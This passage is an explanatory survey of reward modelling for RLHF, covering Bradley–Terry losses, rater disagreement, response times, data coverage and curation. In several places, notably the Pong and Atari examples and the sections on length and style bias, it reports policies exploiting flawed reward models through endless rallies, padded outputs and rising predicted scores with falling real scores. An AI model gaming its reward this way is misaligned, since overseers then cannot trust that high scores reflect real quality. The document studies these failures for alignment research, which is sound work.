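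In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA study by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), one Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test set. A score of −10 from such a model could belong to a good answer or a bad one, and a developer can find out which only by scoring other answers to the same prompt.

Developers therefore choose a zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread, noting that comparisons don't determine where the rewards sit on the scale.

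The zero point matters most when a policy can affect how long it collects rewards. In the robotics and Atari experiments, the reward model scored each moment of play, and a clip's score was the sum of those scores. Adding 1 to every moment adds the same total to two clips of equal length, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. But in a game that can end early, the policy would earn an extra point for every moment it survived, whatever else it did. Normalising prevents an accidental offset from becoming very large, but it cannot find the right offset, because the comparisons contain no information about it.

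For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, adding a constant to the reward of every possible answer does not change which policy is best. It can still make training less efficient, and subtracting one overall average from the rewards does not remove offsets that differ between prompts.

Multiplying every score by a constant changes the predicted preferences. For example, doubling the scores raises a predicted preference of 73 percent to 88 percent. Doubling also has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, because that policy depends on the score divided by $\beta$. A developer who rescales the rewards to a fixed spread therefore has to set $\beta$ afterwards.

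### Where the assumptions fail

As Sun and colleagues spelled out, the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every output has one true score, which each rater perceives with some personal error before picking whichever output seems better. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's errors on two outputs follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. If the errors follow normal distributions instead, the formula becomes a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The two models give almost identical predictions once the scores are rescaled, so the exact shape of the curve causes less trouble than the assumptions behind it, and the logistic version is easier to compute. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is also a special case of a broader family of probabilistic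 reward models.

Because the gaps between scores add up, the model makes a testable prediction. If raters prefer summary A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C 73 percent of the time, they should prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. But raters might split evenly between A and C if A is the clearest and C the least clear, but only A lacks an important detail. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results. The best compromise predicts 58 percent instead of 73 for each of the first two pairs, and 65 percent instead of 50 for the third. The fit can be worse still when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or when groups of raters have opposite preferences. One solution is to score qualities such as clarity and completeness separately, but the developer must then decide how to weigh them.

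**Choice depends only on the gap.** Under Bradley–Terry, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap widens. Real raters sometimes click the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers were random. Half of those random answers would favour each clip, which changes the prediction to

$$P(i \succ j) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_i-r_j) + 0.05$$

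With the random-answer term, no predicted preference can exceed 95 percent or fall below 5 percent. This mainly protects against stray clicks. If the model scores one clip 5 points above another and a rater picks the lower-scored clip, the ordinary loss is 5.0 and keeps growing as the gap widens. With the random-answer term, the loss is 2.9 and can never exceed 3.0, so one careless answer distorts the scores less.

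The random-click term does not solve the problem of unanimous labels. It extends the problem to splits of 95 to 5 or more, because the term accounts for the few dissenting answers and training can keep widening the gap between the scores. The 10 percent error rate was also assumed, not measured.

A rater's choice may also depend on the order of the responses. In the HelpSteer2 data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggested that the later response may leave a stronger impression, or that more capable language models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order prevents a position effect from systematically favouring one kind of response, but the effect still adds noise.

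The loss adds up comparisons as if their errors were independent. They aren't when several comparisons come from one ranking, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters ranked 4 to 9 outputs to the same prompt. A ranking of 9 contains 36 pairs, and each output appears in 8 of them, so a rater who misreads one output may get up to 8 comparisons wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

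They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging their losses:

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of outputs and $\binom{K}{2}$ the number of pairs. The network now trains on each ranking once instead of training on the same outputs repeatedly. A ranking of 9 outputs, which has 36 pairs, also counts no more than a ranking of 4, which has 6. The network scores the 9 outputs once each instead of processing the 36 pairs separately. This change doesn't correct errors that raters share, such as a general preference for longer outputs.

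### Ties, strength and longer rankings

Interfaces that let raters give more than a simple choice need a matching change to the loss. A tie counts as half a vote for each output:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)$$

This loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so a tie pulls them together. A "can't tell" answer removes the pair from the data, so their scores can still differ. If an interface offers only a tie button, it will record both kinds of answer as ties, and training will pull together the scores of some outputs that may differ greatly in quality.

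Some developers prefer not to offer ties. Wang and colleagues wanted raters to look harder at small differences, so they required a choice unless both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. They found some support for this approach, since raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of pairs whose two responses had received the same helpfulness rating.

Raters can also report how strongly they prefer an output. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answers questions with the help of a web browser, recorded preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. Its developers treated 0 as a tie and otherwise kept only the sign, so a strong preference counted the same as a slight one. HelpSteer2 recorded whether the better response was slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using this number, $m$. One, from earlier work by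 Touvron and colleagues, subtracts it from the gap as a margin. The other multiplies the whole loss by it:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -m\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

The table shows how hard each loss pushes the scores apart when a rater has called one response much better.

| Loss | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
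| Scaled by 3 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

With a margin of 3, training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores until it is well above 3, which assumes that "much better" means at least 3 points on the model's scale. Scaling the loss by 3 avoids this assumption and has the same effect as including the comparison three times.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several outputs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an output's chance of being picked is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the remaining outputs. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking A first is 67 percent. The chance of then picking B over C is 73 percent, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49 percent. With two outputs, the formula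 reduces to Bradley–Terry. Plackett–Luce treats a ranking of 9 outputs as 8 successive choices, whereas the InstructGPT loss uses all 36 pairs and averages them to avoid overcounting.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

If raters score responses one at a time, the developer can use regression, training the network to predict the scores directly, usually by minimising the squared difference between prediction and rating. These scores have a fixed meaning. On HelpSteer2's scale, for example, a 4 is a perfectly helpful response and a 0 is not helpful at all. The developer can therefore discard every response that scores below 3, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model does not allow.

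Until recently, nobody could say which approach gave better reward models, because public datasets contained either ratings or comparisons designed for training, but not both for the same outputs. Converting ratings into comparisons is a poor substitute because two responses can both get a 3 even when one is better. Wang and colleagues reported disappointing results from early attempts.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters scored two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale for several qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, then said which they preferred and by how much. Three to five people judged most pairs. Removing pairs with wide disagreement or no overall preference left 7,118 comparisons. The researchers trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score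 a better response above a worse one.

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Helpfulness regression and scaled Bradley–Terry performed about equally well, since their scores differed by only 0.3 points and sampling error alone is about half a point with this many tasks. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information that raters provide. The scaled loss beat the ordinary one by 1.2 points, which supports this. But the margin loss used the same information and gained nothing, so how a loss uses that information matters too.

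Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best result in the table, and a further adjustment to that model's weights raised its score to 94.1. The two kinds of label therefore seem to contain somewhat different information. However, the same people gave both, starting with the ratings. The difference between two ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, so raters may partly have been restating their scores. Raters who only compared outputs might have given different answers. The experiment also used only one dataset, one base model and one test.

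### Strength from response times

Asking people how strong their preference is takes extra effort, and they may not judge it well. Response time is a possible substitute, because people usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model from psychology, to express this relationship as a formula.

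The model represents a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero and drifts towards the better output at a speed equal to the difference in reward, $d$, with random noise along the way. The rater chooses when the tally reaches a boundary, at $+a$ for one output or $-a$ for the other. A large difference gets it there quickly and usually on the right side. If one ignores the times, the choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with a score gap of $2ad$. If $a$ is 1, and $Y$ is +1 when the rater picks the first output and −1 otherwise, then

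$$d = \frac{\text{average of } Y}{\text{average response time}}$$

Response times help most when nearly all raters choose the same output, because the choices then carry little information about the strength of the preference. If $d$ rises from 2 to 4, the share of raters choosing the better output only rises from 98.2 to 99.97 percent, which a developer would need thousands of comparisons to detect, while the average response time halves. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for simple linear rewards, the estimation error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but much more slowly when the method also uses response times. Their experiments, including a task with images, supported the theory but used synthetic and partly synthetic data. With text, response times also include reading time, so a rater may take a minute over an easy choice because both answers are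 long.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, December 2025) sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest. It assumes only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, without an exact formula relating time to strength. Sorting each rater's comparisons separately removes the effect of some people being quicker than others. The method then applies Plackett–Luce to the comparisons instead of the outputs. Each comparison's score is the gap between the scores of its winner and loser, and a dummy item with a fixed score of zero is always ranked last. Minimizing the loss pushes the model towards larger gaps for faster choices and keeps all the gaps above zero. With only one comparison in the list, the loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss.

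With simulated response times, this method needed only 61 to 83 percent of the data to match Bradley–Terry. It performed poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues tested it with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The workers also had to report the strength of their preferences, judge individual qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision.

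The same method did better when it ranked comparisons by how many of four raters agreed. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer test, was 3.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary Bradley–Terry. Using raters' own reports of whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement is a useful signal, but it requires several raters per pair, whereas response time would have taken almost no extra effort to record.

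*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average strength of preferences among raters who want different things. Choices alone do not generally reveal this average, even with unlimited data. The paper proves that adding response times makes it recoverable, even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before deciding. If one group is more cautious, its slow answers will look like weak preferences. The only real data in the paper's test came from a study in which people chose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, not from language models. The paper notes that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times. MultiPref is an exception, and the poor result there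 suggests that developers would need to time the choice separately from the other questions.

### When only the order matters

All these methods estimate the size of the gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues argued that this is often unnecessary. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a developer might generate 500 answers and keep the one with the highest score. Any scores that put the answers in the right order would lead to the same choice.

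A simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry splits each comparison into two separate examples, one labelled as a winner and one as a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict whether an output will win from that output alone, and the predicted log-odds of winning serve as the score. A good answer that happened to be paired with an excellent one is wrongly labelled a loser, but with enough random pairings such errors tend to average out.

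Across more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, the classifiers were generally better than Bradley–Terry at choosing the best of 500 answers. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers held up better with more errors. The experiments used existing reward models in place of human raters. The simulated errors depended only on how close the two answers were in quality, with closer answers producing more errors, so the results do not show how either method performs when human raters share a bias. The models being trained were also small networks and decision trees that used a fixed numerical summary of each text, not full language models.

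Order is enough for best-of-N sampling, but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of score differences also matters. With the penalty used for the Reddit summaries, a score difference of 0.1 changes the policy's odds by a factor of about 7, while a difference of 0.2 changes them by a factor of about 55. Size also matters whenever the result of an action is uncertain, as Kaufmann and colleagues stressed. Suppose a risky action scores 9 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a safe one always scores 4. The risky action has the higher average, 4.5. Taking the square root of every score preserves their order, but the risky action now averages 1.5 and the safe one 2.

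Sun and colleagues also had their simulated raters compare answers to different prompts. This produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. In principle, such comparisons would also determine the offset between scores for different prompts, which same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. Simulated raters can make these comparisons easily because they already have a number for each answer, whereas a person would have to weigh unlike answers against each other, such as a poem and mortgage advice.

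## Which tasks and outputs the rankings must cover

A reward model scores unranked outputs by using features they share with outputs that people have ranked, which works only if the two sets are reasonably alike. Coverage is how well the ranked prompts and outputs represent those the reward model will have to score. A dataset can fall short on either prompts or outputs. If all its prompts are cooking questions, it contains no direct evidence about tax advice. If it includes tax questions but raters only compared mediocre answers with poor ones, their choices don't show what separates a good answer from an excellent one.

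A developer can choose the prompts before training begins, and they stay the same, but the policy's outputs change because reinforcement learning is meant to make them different from the ones the raters saw.

### Why output coverage gets worse during training

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formalizes the problem. The developer samples pairs of outputs from the starting policy, $\pi_1$, and looks for the reward model with the lowest average loss on them. This average weights each kind of output by how often $\pi_1$ writes it. If $\pi_1$ almost never writes a certain kind of answer, the reward model can badly misjudge such answers while barely raising the average loss, yet the new policies that training produces may write them all the time. The paper shows that the fitted reward model is generally not the best one for these later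 policies, even with unlimited comparisons from $\pi_1$. The argument assumes that the network cannot represent people's preferences exactly, which is safe in practice.

In an invented example, the quality of a summary rises with its length up to 200 words and then falls, so that summaries of 50, 100, 150 and 400 words deserve scores of 1.75, 3, 3.75 and 0. The starting policy writes summaries of only the first three lengths. A reward model that is linear in length will learn that 100 extra words add 2 points, which is roughly right for all the summaries in its data. It will then score a 400-word summary 6 points above a 100-word one, when the longer summary should score 3 points lower.

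A well-known real case comes from Pong, a video game in which two players bat a ball back and forth and score when the opponent misses. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one experiment they collected all of them at the start. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

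Christiano and colleagues explained that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This makes sense because an untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so early clips contain many lost points and few won ones. The game gives +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. Suppose the reward model learns only the −1 and gives 0 for everything else. An endless rally and a 21–0 victory then both total 0, and an attacking shot that risks a miss can lower the total but never raise it.

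A program with access to the game's score made all 5,500 comparisons, so human error cannot explain the result. The researchers did not report how often the endless rallies occurred, and they averaged only three runs. They still took the generally poor results from using only early comparisons as evidence that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

A reward model may cover only the situations that one policy reached, even if it received feedback throughout training. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers froze a fully trained Atari reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy's predicted score rose while its actual game score plummeted. It had probably found situations that the first policy never visited, so the reward model had no comparisons for them.

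### From Reddit posts to news articles

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested prompt coverage by applying two reward models trained on Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. The model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with raters on 66.5 percent of news comparisons, and the model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed on 62.4 percent. Two raters agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time.

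The larger model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have, even though it had never trained on news articles. However, this was a fairly easy test, since the task was still to summarise English prose. Even at equal agreement rates, a reward model's errors can also do more harm than raters' errors. Raters' random disagreements tend to cancel out, whereas a reward model may make the same mistake every time, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

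The researchers found one such mistake by asking raters to improve summaries with small edits, then checking whether the reward model preferred the edited versions.

| Test of the larger reward model | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the improved summary | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Prefers the improved summary when the edit shortened it | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Prefers the original to a version that swaps people's roles | 97.2% | not reported |

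The reward model was good at detecting who did what to whom, and nearly as good as people at recognising improvements in general. But it chose improvements that shortened the summary 20 percentage points less often than improvements in general, while for people the drop was about 8 points. The raters' taste for longer summaries therefore explains only part of the model's bias towards them.

This happened even though the researchers had tried to limit the influence of length by keeping only Reddit posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

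### When length or formatting stands in for quality

A reward model can learn to favour long outputs even if raters don't care about length. Suppose raters always choose the more complete summary, which is also the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs. A network that only counts words can predict 80 of the 100 choices by scoring the longer summary 1.4 points higher (the natural logarithm of 80/20). Only the other 20 pairs show that completeness matters and length doesn't. If length is easier for the network to detect, the network may rely on it heavily, and a policy can then raise its score by padding its outputs.

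To solve this, the developer needs more pairs in which the shorter summary is better. More comparisons of the same kind won't help, because four out of five of the new pairs will also favor the longer summary. The same applies to headings, bullet points, a confident tone and anything else that tends to accompany good answers in the data.

RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company Skywork AI, reported how often several reward models chose the better answer in these pairs and in pairs with matched styles. Guessing would score 50 percent.

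| Reward model | Matched style | Worse answer has better style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first two models did worse than guessing when the answer with better style had worse substance. The second, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference project, was among the top models on the original RewardBench, so a high score there doesn't rule out this bias. The last model is Skywork's own, and most of its advantage probably comes from its training data.

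Contradictory preferences may make the problem worse. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. They gave no figures, called the finding "under-studied" and left it out of the main paper, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

The arithmetic of the loss makes the hypothesis plausible. If raters compare a brief answer with a detailed one in 100 pairs and prefer each in 50, the updates for brevity cancel out and the network learns no preference about it. If the answer with bullet points happens to win 60 of those pairs, the best-fitting score for bullet points is 0.4 (the natural logarithm of 60/40). Bullet points are then the only consistent signal in the data, though perhaps no rater cared about them. Liu and colleagues reported that stating the intended preference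 alongside each pair helped to avoid this, presumably because the network could then learn that some requests call for brevity and others for detail.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model can make that distinction. Each test item has four answers in different styles and, for each answer, three differently worded prompts that call for its style. A reward model that always prefers bullet points will choose the same answer every time and be right for only a quarter of the prompts.

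### Collecting fresh rankings

The most direct response to the Pong problem is to keep asking raters about the policy's latest outputs. Christiano and colleagues started with clips from an untrained policy, then collected new comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the number of training steps completed. Under this schedule, raters make as many comparisons between steps 1 million and 2 million as between steps 2 million and 4 million. The reward model therefore gets many comparisons early in training and still gets some evidence about skilled play.

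The summarisation team instead sent raters a large batch of comparisons, retrained their models on everything collected so far and repeated the process. They switched to batches as part of an effort to improve label quality, after an earlier project found that raters were judging something different from what the researchers wanted. With batches, though, the policy has longer to drift before anyone checks its outputs.

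Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a trade-off in how often to refresh the rankings. Refreshing too often leaves the existing rankings underused in training, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They add that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples from those regions.

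Fresh rankings also have a weakness, because the reward model influences which outputs people see. If it wrongly gives low scores to jokes, the policy will stop making them, and later batches will contain no jokes that raters could rank highly to correct the error. Features that the model overrates become more common, so raters have many chances to reject them, but only if the outputs they compare still vary. Casper and colleagues point out that errors can build up and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse outputs.

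Some researchers have tried to adapt the reward model without new human labels. *MetaRM* (2024) found that as the policy's outputs shift, the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt bunch together and no longer distinguish the answers. Its method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons and is meant to keep scores apart on the new outputs. It reported improvements over three to four rounds. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapted a reward model to unlabelled outputs from the latest policy, and the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model. Such methods can carry old preferences over to new outputs, but they cannot learn a preference that the old comparisons never revealed, such as that winning a point in Pong is good.

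### Sampling from several policies

A developer can also cover a wider range of outputs from the start by collecting them from several sources. For each Reddit post, the summarisation team used summaries from the current policy, the starting policy, various baseline models and the poster. Older sources keep styles in the data that the current policy no longer produces, which should help with the missing jokes.

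*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes this much further, with answers from 30 language models in 12 families. It adds further variety by picking a principle at random (helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty) to guide the model for each answer.

When the labeling budget is fixed, each comparison between two other models' answers leaves one fewer between answers the policy would produce. Using a variety of models can also introduce new shortcuts. If one model writes better answers and also uses more headings, the reward model may learn to reward headings. Drawing both answers in a pair from the same model makes this less likely, but also makes the answers more alike and harder to rank.

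### Asking where the reward models disagree

Raters' time is limited, so developers want to spend it on the most informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. They sent raters the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most.

Suppose the three models give clip A a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of beating clip B, and all give clip C a 50 percent chance of beating clip D. The average prediction is 50 percent for both pairs. But all three models rate C and D as about equal, while the data leave the comparison between A and B unsettled, so asking people to compare A and B should improve the models more.

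This method did worse than random selection on some of the 2017 tasks, and Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation. They wrote that they would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the answer. Models may disagree about a pair only because it is unusual, and learning about unusual pairs may not help with ordinary ones. Models may also agree because they all lack the same data. For example, three models trained without any clips of a point being won in Pong may all give such clips a score of zero, and the method would then pass over clips that raters need to see. Casper and colleagues also warn that measures of a neural network's confidence can be unreliable.

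Newer work is divided on whether better selection rules help. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) developed a rule with a theoretical guarantee on the number of labels it needs. On real and synthetic data, the rule consistently beat existing methods in reward model accuracy and best-of-N sampling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule that selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then filters pairs by the gap between their rewards. It found that random choice was hard to beat at the same budget. Unlike the first paper, it took its pairs from the current policy, a modern language model whose outputs may already be varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well. It also trained the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Random selection is therefore a sensible default, and developers should test any more complex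 rule against it on the task at hand.

Liu and colleagues looked for known mistakes instead of disagreement between models. They tested their reward model on pairs that people had carefully checked, then searched a large pool for pairs similar to each one. They retrieved eight if the model gave the better answer less than a 50 percent chance of winning, four if it gave a 60 percent chance, and one if it gave a 90 percent chance. This can expose mistakes that several models would share, but only if the checked set contains examples of them.

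### More data or better data

Collecting more comparisons brings steady but small gains. In the summarisation study, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model added about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, which is three doublings, adds about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, another 3.3 points would require 512,000 comparisons. The researchers had also collected the study's comparisons carefully and for a single task.

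In Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons of mixed quality from more than 40 public sources. Language models had generated the prompts or answers in over 99 percent of them. Adding 12 million of these comparisons to the starting set without curation did not improve the reward model. In a separate test, a model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from training on the best single dataset.

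The researchers curated the data in two stages. In the first, people checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled more of it after seeing similar human-checked examples. In the second, the researchers trained one reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it, along with other automatic judges, to decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. They kept about 26 million pairs. With an earlier version of the dataset, a reward model with 8 billion parameters needed only 290,000 curated pairs to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion.

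In a test of one round of curation, human curation raised the average score by 2.3 points, whereas filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. The gain also depended on the information and tools raters had. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points. Those who also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain improved it by 1.1 points, and those who could also use search engines and language models to check claims improved it by 3.2. This supports the idea that some apparent disagreements about preference are failures to check facts.

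We can't tell from these results whether the gains came from better labels or better coverage, because curation changes both. Liu and colleagues gave priority to pairs with objective, uncontroversial answers and discarded pairs that the raters could not settle. They also noticed that the benchmarks contain mostly clear-cut pairs, so their curated data may suit the benchmarks unusually well. The large gains are therefore better evidence about factual and technical questions than about matters of taste. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

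The dataset is also uneven across tasks. Information requests (40.4 percent) and coding (32.7 percent) make up most of it, while creative writing accounts for 4.1 percent, editing for 0.41 percent and role-play for 0.37 percent. Even 0.37 percent of 40 million pairs is 148,000 pairs, but a policy trained mainly to write fiction will depend on a part of the data that had little influence on the reward model.

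### Other languages

More than 95 percent of the Skywork pairs are in English. This is typical of preference data, so other languages are a natural test of coverage. According to *mR3* (2025), existing reward models still perform worse outside English, and few researchers have studied multilingual ones.

The number of comparisons in each language only partly explains the gap. *CroCo* (2026) used a benchmark that translates prompts and answers into 23 languages, and one of the Skywork models did better on it than earlier baselines even though its comparisons were mostly in English. The underlying language model had probably already learned enough about other languages to apply English preferences to them. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the gap also varies among models that judge answers about images. The InternVL-3.5 family scored about 3 percentage points lower outside English when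 judging whether answers contained invented details. The Qwen3-VL family lost only 0.3 points on the same task but 2 points on mathematics, and some GPT models did slightly better outside English.

Translated tests show whether a reward model can apply the same standard in another language. Rankings from speakers of that language would still be needed to learn whether they share that standard, for instance about how direct an answer should be.

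A model can also learn to prefer answers for their language rather than their quality. *CroCo* trained policies on pairs whose two answers were in different languages. Results were best when the prompt was in the language of the preferred answer. When the prompt was in the language of the rejected answer, the policy was learning to prefer an answer in the wrong language, and performance fell in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French.

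### Long agent tasks

Coverage is hardest when a policy acts over many steps, as when it edits files and runs programs to fix a software bug. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,518 records of such work. They averaged 28 steps on one set of software tasks and 33 on a set of command-line tasks, and the longest had 200. An early error can affect many later steps, so two runs that begin identically may soon reach very different situations.

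Suppose each step of a run has a 2 percent chance of leading to a situation unlike anything in the ranked data. The chance of this happening at least once is 45 percent after 30 steps and 98 percent after 200. Longer runs also take longer to judge, so the same budget covers fewer comparisons. Casper and colleagues describe this trade-off for long conversations and expect it to make the method less effective there, however the developer resolves it.

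One option is to judge an agent's individual steps. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) tests reward models on this in seven scenarios, covering perception, planning and safety. It notes that nobody had yet evaluated multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text, as reward models for agents. A single step is quick to assess, but deleting a file may look harmless until the program needs it 20 steps later. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) therefore has reward models compare whole runs, including how well the policy planned and recovered from errors. It found no existing benchmark dedicated to this.

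The training pairs came from ordinary runs by several models, runs with deliberately inserted errors, and runs that differed by only a small edit. As in the summarisation tests, small edits help because when two runs are almost identical in length and style, a reward model can only tell them apart by what the edit changed.

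## Why raters disagree, and what to do with their labels

When several people compare the same two outputs, they often choose different ones. Most developers never see this because they pay for only one label per pair. Researchers have used the few datasets with several labels per pair to measure how often raters disagree, work out why, and test ways to handle the conflicting labels.

### Measuring agreement

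The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same output. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 73 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both raters chose at random but kept their usual habits, such as favouring the output on the left. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

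Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs. If each picks the left-hand output half the time, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.5 and kappa is 0.46. If each picks it 80 percent of the time, $p_e$ is 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²) and kappa is 0.16.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends statistics that correct for chance agreement over raw percentages. Cohen's kappa suits two raters, and the related Krippendorff's alpha suits projects where different raters judge different items. But neither can reveal a bias that raters share. Two people who always choose the longer output will agree on every pair, and if the outputs appear in random order, their kappa will be 1.

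*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports raw agreement rates. Raters agreed with the OpenAI researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. Both figures come from pairs of summaries by a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate, and exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent. The margins of error were 2 and 4 points, respectively, so the difference between the two rates may be due to chance.

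Agreement also depended on the pair. Researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy, and about 80 percent when one came from an imitation model and the other from the Reddit poster. Raters may find it even harder to agree about open-ended conversation. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that Anthropic's team found poor average agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers who rated its assistant in 2022. The team also found that a rater's agreement with researchers did not reliably predict the quality of the rater's conversations.

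For some pairs, OpenAI had enough labels to take the majority choice of three raters. This raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. A simple model roughly reproduces the gain. If every pair has a right answer and each person independently finds it 83 percent of the time, two people will agree on 72 percent of pairs, and a majority of three will agree with a fourth person on 78 percent.

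However, the arithmetic is the same if nobody makes a mistake and 17 percent of people prefer the other summary. A developer therefore can't tell from agreement rates alone whether raters are careless or have different tastes.

### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read the pairs to find out why raters disagreed. They used the individual labels collected for MultiPref (four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (three to five raters for each of about 12,000), including the contested pairs that HelpSteer2's public version leaves out. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each rater's preference from the difference between that rater's two helpfulness scores.

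The researchers called a pair "diverging" if raters preferred different responses, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

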